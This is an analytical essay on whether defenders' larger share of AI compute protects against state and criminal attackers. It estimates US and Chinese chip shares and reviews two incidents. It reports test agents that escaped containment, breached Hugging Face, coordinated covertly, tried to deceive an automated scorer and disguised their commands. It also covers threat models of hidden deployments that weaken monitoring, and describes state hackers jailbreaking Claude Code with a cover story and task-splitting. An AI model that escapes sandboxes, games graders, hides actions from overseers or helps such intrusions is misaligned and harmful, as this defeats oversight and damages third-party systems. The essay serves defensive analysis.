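# When the cyber attacker is not a compute minority: hostile states and large criminal industries

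## The argument that defenders hold most of the compute

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialized AI chips, used to train and run AI models. One argument for optimism about AI and computer security, the compute-majority argument, is that a hostile AI, or a person misusing one, would control only a tiny share of the world's compute, while everyone with an interest in stopping the attack would control nearly all the rest. Defenders could then put far more AI labor into finding weaknesses, watching networks and repairing damage than the attacker could put into the attack. This argument suits a small, isolated attacker. It is much less clear whether it also holds against great powers with their own data centers and models, sanctioned states, the contractors and gangs that work for them, and criminal industries that earn billions.

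### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The closest example so far of the attacker that the argument describes appeared in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. One was an internal research model that it never meant to release. The models ran as AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions with software tools. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities, and that it relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped that environment, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

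Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure. Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, and every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems requested only a simulation. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the test. But they took credentials and moved through several internal clusters, so the small loss probably reflects what the agents were after as much as how well the defense worked.

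Hugging Face detected the attack within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, credits a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real warnings from noise. The company then had AI agents read the full log of the attack, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It may have lost some time before responding, because the intruder had spread over a weekend and one of the listed repairs suggests a delay. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

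OpenAI took longer to notice its own role in the breach. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led its staff to discover the connection on July 20, and they stopped the tests. By July 23 the company reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found one more copy running on July 29.

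Two outside groups, the model evaluator METR and the safety organization Redwood Research, then investigated the agents' behavior. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them worked together on the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agents attacked it to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents already had a general way to produce the answers, and that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer in order to fool it. The investigators' account is stronger because they had the agents' own messages.

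Commentators dispute whether the models "went rogue", as some of the press put it. Newport (2026), in *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?*, objects that such test systems exist to get around restrictions and break into servers, and blames carelessness at OpenAI. *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, a Columbia Journalism Review column by Anika Collier Navaroli, adds that humanlike language lets companies escape responsibility for flaws in what they design. It cites the Associated Press's advice that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to "misaligned strategies", meaning ways of solving a task that the developers did not intend. Newport is right that OpenAI had set the models to hacking, but it had not set them to hack Hugging Face or deceive the scorer. The label does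 not affect a count of compute, because the attack needs the same chips either way.

### Who makes the argument, and how it runs

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) uses the argument to support the claim that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people that does not act as they intend. Barak begins with North Korea, which has an estimated arsenal of more than 50 nuclear weapons. With that arsenal, it might have ruled the world two hundred years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other states are so much stronger. The damage a hostile agent can do therefore depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

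Barak then treats intelligence, as a rough approximation, as measurable in units of compute. The world can use compute for attack, defense, or neutral, profit-making work. Order holds today because societies spend more on policing, defense and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on harm. AI lets both sides achieve more with the same resources. Barak concludes that the present balance should last as long as the intelligence used for defense dominates the intelligence used for attack.

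The essay qualifies this argument. AI may amplify attackers' efforts more than defenders', which would change the ratio that counts as safe, though Barak points out that the amplification is not infinite. Effort may rise faster than damage in very large attacks, since it is much harder to kill a thousand people in one terrorist attack than in many small ones. Attackers may also not be short of intelligence. Looking back at Pearl Harbor, September 11 and October 7, Barak thinks that better intelligence would often have helped the defenders most, and that attackers who had foreseen the results might never have struck. The essay's conclusion concerns only the survival of humanity and leaves room for massive harm, so it offers much less than a hospital or a power company wants from its defenses.

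Neutral compute, such as chips that generate advertisements or recommend films, is easy to overlook in this scheme. It does nothing to stop an intrusion, even when its owner would want the intrusion stopped. Elsewhere in the essay, Barak calls for a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times. A majority of chips therefore helps the defense only if somebody assigns them to it. The choice of example also matters, because Barak counts rogue states among the attackers but uses North Korea, which ranks 178th in the world in GDP per person.

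In a reply to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, one writer on the forum LessWrong agreed with all of its claims, at least in direction, but rejected many of the arguments for them. The writer thought misuse of models through companies' services was a tiny fraction of the risk from powerful AI, and worried more about models that scheme against their own developers.

This argument resembles an older one that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose that people with trustworthy AI control 99% of the world's resources and hostile AI controls 1%. If every good strategy open to the hostile side is equally open to the majority, the majority should be able to keep about 99% in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing proof shows that a player has a good strategy without showing what it is. The majority does not have to copy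 its opponent's moves one at a time, which would leave it always a move behind.

Christiano also listed ways in which the assumption could fail. For example, a hostile AI could threaten to kill people, who might be unable to make an equal threat in return because the AI might be less fragile than they are. The argument also holds only if the majority is not busy fighting itself. One critic has gone much further and disputed that a larger share of resources is enough, maintaining that, with offense as strong as it is today, a hostile group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory.

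### The compute ratio

Testing the argument requires a common unit for computing power. The H100-equivalent expresses any stock of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two. Developers need compute for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which is running a trained model. An attack or defense in progress consists mostly of inference. Newport explains that a language model on its own only generates text, so a control program, called a harness, has to prompt it repeatedly, pass its output to software tools and return the results. Each round uses more inference compute. Twice the chips can run roughly twice as many copies of the same agent, so a count of chips can stand in for a count of agents.

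Four quantities then describe any contest:

- *s* is the attacker's share of the world's compute.
- *a* is the fraction of that share that the attacker uses for attack.
- *c* is the share held by the defending coalition, meaning the companies, governments and other owners whose compute counts on the defenders' side.
- *d* is the fraction of the coalition's share that it uses for defense.

The compute ratio *R* divides the compute at work on defense by the compute at work on attack:

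R = (d × c) / (a × s)

The world's total stock of chips appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so the ratio depends only on shares of that stock. The argument holds only if *R* is greater than the exchange ratio *k*, the number of units of defensive compute needed to offset one unit of offensive compute.

If a lone hostile agent, or a swarm of them, holds 0.01% of the world's compute and uses all of it for attack, while the coalition holds nearly 100% and devotes 1% of that to defense, then *R* is about 0.01 divided by 0.0001, or 100. The ratio of compute owned would be about 10,000, and the difference comes entirely from *d*. *R* is just as sensitive to *s*. If the attacker held 1% of the world's compute and used all of it, and the coalition still devoted 1% to defense, *R* would fall to about 1.

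The value of *k* reflects everything that a count of chips leaves out. Attackers choose the time and the target, while defenders have to protect the whole attack surface, meaning every point at which someone could attack a system. One side may have better models than the other. Even if an AI writes a fix quickly, the fix may have to wait for a person to approve and install it. But defenders know their own systems, and they can use the same tools as attackers to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Barak's remark that AI may amplify attack and defense unequally is about *k*. There is no reason to expect *k* to be the same for every kind of target, and nobody can draw a conclusion from a large *R* without comparing it with the *k* that applies.

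### Four premises behind a large ratio

The lone-agent example depends on four assumptions: the attacker is small, defenders can cut it off, the other owners of compute are all on one side, and their compute is available to defend the systems under attack.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had little compute, as the argument assumes, because they ran on part of one company's research computing. A country with large data centers of its own does not fit that assumption, and how far *R* falls against such a country depends on how the world's chips are divided among nations. A state will rarely use all its compute for attack, because its companies and citizens want it for other things, and this keeps *a* low in normal times. But a government can raise *a* by decree, so a defender cannot safely assume that it will stay at last year's level.

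Cutting an attacker off is easiest when someone else controls the model. Users can reach a closed model only through its maker's service, and the maker can monitor accounts and close them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own chips, and no company can withdraw those copies. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know which kind of model it had faced. Finding out depended on cooperation from OpenAI, whose staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and contacted the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the research model. A government that had ordered the intrusion would not have contacted Hugging Face or shut the model down. Against such an attacker, defenders have to rely more heavily on deterrence.

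An attacker may be hard to shut down even without a state behind it. METR has used the term "rogue replication" for a scenario in which AI agents copy themselves and obtain their own compute. Some researchers who take the scenario seriously concede that such agents would probably never obtain as many chips as a well-funded lawful company. But they argue that the agents could survive as many small, separate cells, much as insurgent groups and hacker networks have survived far stronger opponents. Skeptics answer that the agents become easier to find the more they do, and that authorities could block them from paying for compute. Both sides accept that the agents would hold a small minority of compute, but they disagree about whether that would be enough to let defenders eliminate them.

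The premise that all other owners cooperate held in July, when the two companies shared their evidence. Schneier asks readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese model from a Chinese company, and expects that it would have caused an international crisis. A large block of compute would then leave *c*, and some of it might join *s*. Cotra describes how a similar shift could happen inside a single company. Agents could set up a hidden deployment on a developer's own chips, weaken the systems meant to find it and recruit newer models. The attacker would then be using compute that had been counted as defensive. In August 2026, Cotra thought that frontier agents would likely be capable of establishing such a deployment within six months, but added that the agents in the July incident were not trying very hard to hide. There is still some evidence for the concern. In about 7% of the transcripts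 that the investigators studied, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another.

The last premise, that defensive compute reaches the systems under attack, failed at Hugging Face. When its staff began to analyze the attack, they first tried leading closed models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on closed models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run its own model during an emergency.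 A victim with neither would have had no help from the compute behind the closed models, even though that compute would have counted toward *c*.

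## How AI compute is divided between the United States and China

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 15%. Both figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI chips, models and data centers. The United States is far ahead in every estimate, but the range matters for *R* because an attacker at the top of it would have three times the compute of one at the bottom.

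### Three ways to count

Epoch AI's most recent estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate combines customs records with figures for domestic production. Customs records suit this purpose because nearly every advanced AI chip crosses a border on its way to a data center. Companies package almost all of these chips in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a report for a Taiwanese news service. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but much lower by computing power because Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips, partly because of US export controls.

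Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers chip sales largely from Nvidia's reported revenue and chip prices, then divides the chips among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it covers only five chip designers, of which Huawei is the only Chinese one. The 5% figure predates April 30, 2026, when Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to the data.

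The highest of the three figures is also the oldest, and comes from a database of GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips wired together to work as one machine. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, about three quarters of the performance of such clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Researchers built the database one cluster at a time from news reports and company announcements, and sometimes had to guess the number of chips from a site's power supply. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, warn that the Chinese entries cover only verified systems and are therefore a lower bound. China's share could still be below 15%, because the database misses clusters in other countries too.

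The customs and ownership counts nearly agree once chips missing from the ownership count are added. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies' 5% came to a little over 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips adds about 3 percentage points. Chips from Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese designers add about 1 more, based on sales figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The sum is between 9% and 10%, almost the same as the customs figure. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the customs count runs into 2026 and every part of the sum is uncertain, but 10% is the best single figure for the compute inside China.

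### Smuggled chips

The smuggling estimate is the least certain part of that sum. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of it.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips reaching buyers. For the supply-side estimate, it added up the chips in indictments and investigative reporting and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company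 whose Malaysian data centers reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators surely miss many others. Epoch AI assumed that they detect between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

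On the buyers' side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got a median of about 700,000 chips. It then blended the two results. They roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both.

Trade statistics also suggest a large flow. Juniewicz notes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mismatched trade records are weak evidence on their own, because China records the country where a product was made, Taiwan records the country it ships to, and the same customs category includes ordinary servers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that the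 restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI's data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.3 million, well above Epoch AI's median, although the 1.5-gigawatt estimate may include chips that arrived in 2026.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that they have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or 14% of the world's stock. Renting from foreign data centers is the largest source, at about 1 million, ahead of domestic production, legal imports and smuggling. The rental figure is also the least certain, because the large US cloud companies would not disclose how much compute they rent to Chinese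 customers. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, came to nearly the same total.

In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relayed a forecast that China's remote access to foreign chips would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A month later, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many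 US-owned buyers. The October forecast is therefore probably too high, but Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Which way China's share is moving

China's share of AI compute is falling. The United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何, compared with 72% over the whole period since 2022. Epoch AI's ownership data also show China's share falling through 2025.

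China has less AI compute mainly because it cannot make enough chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer, to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, its expected output is 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Google's chips widen the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps make them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year.

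Huawei's AI chip production is currently limited most by high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the chip. Much of its recent production used foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

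The largest data centers show the same gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to gauge how much power the computers can draw, and Huawei's sales history to infer which chips they probably use. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. But large sites matter most for training. A government that wanted to run thousands of separate attacking agents could spread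 them over many smaller sites.

Imports could reverse the decline much faster than Huawei could. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million exported H200s, an Nvidia chip with roughly the raw computing power of an H100, would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved imports on a large scale. That stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. China's share is therefore low partly because Beijing has limited imports to push its companies toward domestic chips, a policy it could change.

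China would have less trouble finding power and buildings for the chips. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of electricity supply that could help China narrow the gap. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. The US lead in data center capacity is therefore a little over two to one, compared with about seven to one in AI compute. National shares of AI compute can also change quickly, because the amount of new compute sold worldwide doubles about every nine months and soon far exceeds what is already installed.

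Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models how US policy might change the balance. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent from large US cloud companies, the American lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on how much China's chip production grows. If Washington instead enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales, the lead reaches 12 to 1 in 2027 and by 2030 either rises to 17 to 1 or falls to 5 to 1, again depending on Chinese production. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two is most likely.

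### Who holds the American share

Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, several times as much as all Chinese companies owned together. The 71% owned by these five companies differs from the 72% located in the United States because the companies also have data centers abroad, and other owners, such as SpaceX, have chips in the United States.

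Most of this compute serves customers. All five companies except Meta run large cloud businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from such providers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta used about half of its own to run recommendation systems for posts and advertisements. The remaining AI compute worldwide goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and uses such as image generation and robotics.

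The United States has little spare AI compute. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that a rival developer had built for itself. If the US government wanted a tenth of American compute for defense in an emergency, it would have to take most of that from companies already using it.

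### Owning, hosting and commanding compute

A company can own a chip in one country while a customer in another uses it, and it may be that neither government can control how it is used. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) similarly distinguishes between where companies in the AI supply chain are based and where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine of the supply chain positions it tracks, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. The report concludes that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to establish government control.

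The method used to count AI chips can change which country they are assigned to. One of the larger clusters in ChinaTalk's estimate is in Johor, Malaysia, and involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. If Oracle owns the chips, they count as American by ownership, Malaysian by customs records, and Chinese by user. In a cyber conflict, ByteDance could run models on them until someone cut off its access.

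The US government now has more ways to cut off such customers. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues collected, Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and operators with Chinese tenants began trying to sell their chips. The response was fast, but it only denied compute to one group of users. Using the same chips for defense would require staff, suitable models and permission to enter the networks under attack.

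Beijing has shown a comparable power to deny companies imported chips by holding back the H200s in Hong Kong. This suggests that Chinese companies follow government orders on chips even when they don't have enough, but it does not show how quickly the government could take over machines already running.

### The ratio between two countries

The customs count gives a national version of *R*. Suppose the defending coalition is the United States alone, with *c* = 72%, and the attacker is China, with *s* = 10%. Suppose also that the United States puts 1% of its compute into defense, so *d* = 1%. If China puts 1% of its compute into attack, then

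R = (0.01 × 0.72) / (0.01 × 0.10) = 7.2

If China puts in 10%, *R* falls to 0.72, and the attacker has more compute at work than the defender even though the defender owns seven times as much. The values of *d* and *a* are assumptions, and nobody has published a measurement of either.

At the end of 2025, 1% of the American stock of compute was about 144,000 H100-equivalents, and 1% of the Chinese stock was about 20,000. Ten percent of the Chinese stock was about 200,000, or two and a half sites the size of Horinger. To bring *R* back up to 7.2, the United States would have to put 1.44 million H100-equivalents into defense, nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the time for all its research, training and customers.

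Using a different count of Chinese compute changes the result less than using a different value of *a*. The table keeps *c* at 72% and *d* at 1%.

| How China's share is measured | *s* | *R* if *a* = 1% | *R* if *a* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | 5% | 14.4 | 1.44 |
| Chips in China, from customs records | 10% | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones | 14% | 5.1 | 0.51 |
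| Known clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% | 4.8 | 0.48 |

*R* changes by a factor of three between the lowest share and the highest, and by a factor of ten between the two values of *a*. The figures for rented chips are slightly too favorable to the defender, because some of those chips may be in the United States and so be counted on both sides.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents adds some error, because the unit measures arithmetic speed, and running agents also depends heavily on memory. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. They count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. The unit may overstate the capacity of Huawei's chips, since their less mature software probably keeps them from reaching their rated speed. China's share of the capacity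 to run agents could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

When both countries use the same fraction of their compute, *R* is the ratio of their stocks. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 then give values of *R* between 3 and 17. To cancel out the American lead, China would have to use three times the American fraction at the low end of that range and 17 times at the high end. Export controls can thus increase the fraction of its compute that China needs for a surge without ruling one out. If the United States attacked and both countries used equal fractions, China would be at a disadvantage, with an *R* of about 0.14.

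Which government could raise its fraction faster is a matter of judgment. The United States has the larger reserve, and most of it belongs to a few companies, so the government would have few owners to persuade. But defensive compute has to reach thousands of separate organizations, each with its own systems and reasons to refuse. An attacking government needs only a few sites under its control and can prepare them in secret. China's AI companies would suffer more from losing a tenth of a scarce supply, so a long surge would hurt them, though a short one might not. China could probably raise *a* from 1% to 10% before the United States noticed and raised *d* to match. In a longer contest, the United States could put in far more compute, if the organizations under attack could use it.

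## Chinese state hackers on an American model: the 2025 Claude Code campaign

The calculations above assume that China would attack with its own share of the world's compute. But in the best-known espionage campaign run largely by AI agents, hackers whom Anthropic believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. The attack therefore ran on American compute, through a service whose owner could read the hackers' requests and close their accounts.

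### From assistant to attacker

State hackers had used American models before. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five state-linked groups had been using language models: two from China and one each from Russia, North Korea and Iran. They mostly used them for ordinary office tasks. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, asked about satellite and radar technology. The North Korean group drafted messages probably meant to trick experts on North Korea, and the Iranian group wrote fraudulent emails and fixed errors in its code. One of the Chinese groups used the models much like a search engine, and a model refused to help it with apparently malicious code.

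Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models it and OpenAI monitored. It recognized the groups from infrastructure it already tracked and shared what it knew with OpenAI. The companies disabled all of the groups' accounts, and Microsoft promised to notify other AI providers whenever it saw hackers using their services.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes how hackers came to rely more heavily on models during 2025. In March, hackers were copying text to and from a chatbot to build malware. Once Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster. By the summer, Anthropic had found an intruder who used Claude inside victims' networks but still directed the operation closely.

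### The campaign

In mid-September, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

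The operators had built a control program around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude, which worked on several targets at once. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. The copies of Claude relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. People approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and using stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. In one example, the copies of Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

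Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. The estimate appears to leave out the preparation. Klein said that building the control program was the hardest part of the operation and took the most human labor. He also estimated that the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without the AI. Claude therefore reduced the number of skilled operators the group needed, but the group still needed some.

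Claude also made things up and often overstated its findings. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result that mattered. This weakens the link between chips and attacks that the compute ratio assumes, because running more agents also produces more doubtful claims for the same people to check.

### What Anthropic could see and stop

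Each of the 30 targets could see at most an intrusion into its own network, while Anthropic had logs of the attackers' requests to Claude for all of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's staff traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organizations and shared information with the authorities. They used Claude to analyze the logs, much as Hugging Face later used AI agents to analyze the record of the attack on it.

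The logs also helped with attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped during a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, because many people share a time zone and anyone can fake a schedule. But Klein also cited infrastructure and behavior that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that suited the Ministry of State Security. He withheld some evidence. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

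A later case better shows how much a provider can learn about its users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organizations and used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic concluded that the operators probably lived in Changsha and that two of them were computing undergraduates. It also learned that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. A victim could hardly have learned this from traces in its own network.

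A provider can also limit which abilities it offers and to whom. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which carry extra safeguards. All the hacking operations in its 2026 report used weaker Claude models.

### Late detection and a partial view

Anthropic has not said when the GTG-1002 campaign began. It concedes that the operators' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, and that only their sustained activity exposed them. The weekends and holiday they took off suggest that they had been active for weeks. By the time Anthropic finished investigating, several intrusions had succeeded, and the group had apparently passed some of its access on to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network and has a working password, so the warnings to victims were at least as important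 as the bans.

At a House hearing in December 2025, lawmakers asked why Anthropic had needed two weeks to identify the attackers. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, answered that the group had put great resources and skill into evading the safeguards. CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack* reports that Representative Seth Magaziner thought any request to look for vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. But legitimate security staff make the same request every day. Anthropic told the publication that it relies mostly on monitoring how users behave, and a suspicious pattern takes time to form. A filter that stopped GTG-1002 at its first request would probably have stopped many defenders too, as other companies' filters did when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack on its own systems.

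Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. If the group used other companies' models, no single provider had the whole record. Axios reported that Graham told the hearing AI companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing information about new threats with the government and with one another. Microsoft's February 2024 promise covered part of this need but bound only Microsoft. Attackers can also use stolen accounts, which make their activity look like a paying customer's.

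In a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) took the case as proof of what a well-resourced state can do with commercial American models "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". Graham agreed that such attackers would find other ways to get the technology, and called for a ban on selling high-performance chips to China. The case supports such a ban, because a group that loses access to American models can still run Chinese ones if it has enough chips.

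### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the 2025 report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organizations could use to check for the same intruders. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that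 Claude was hijacked*.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted much more detail. Easterly wrote that without examples of prompts, code and failures, outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had accelerated and which tasks ordinary tools would have handled just as well.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. Klein also agreed that the operation was "not fully automatic". Anthropic's report partly answers Tentler by explaining that the attackers gave the model only small tasks that looked harmless and a plausible cover story.

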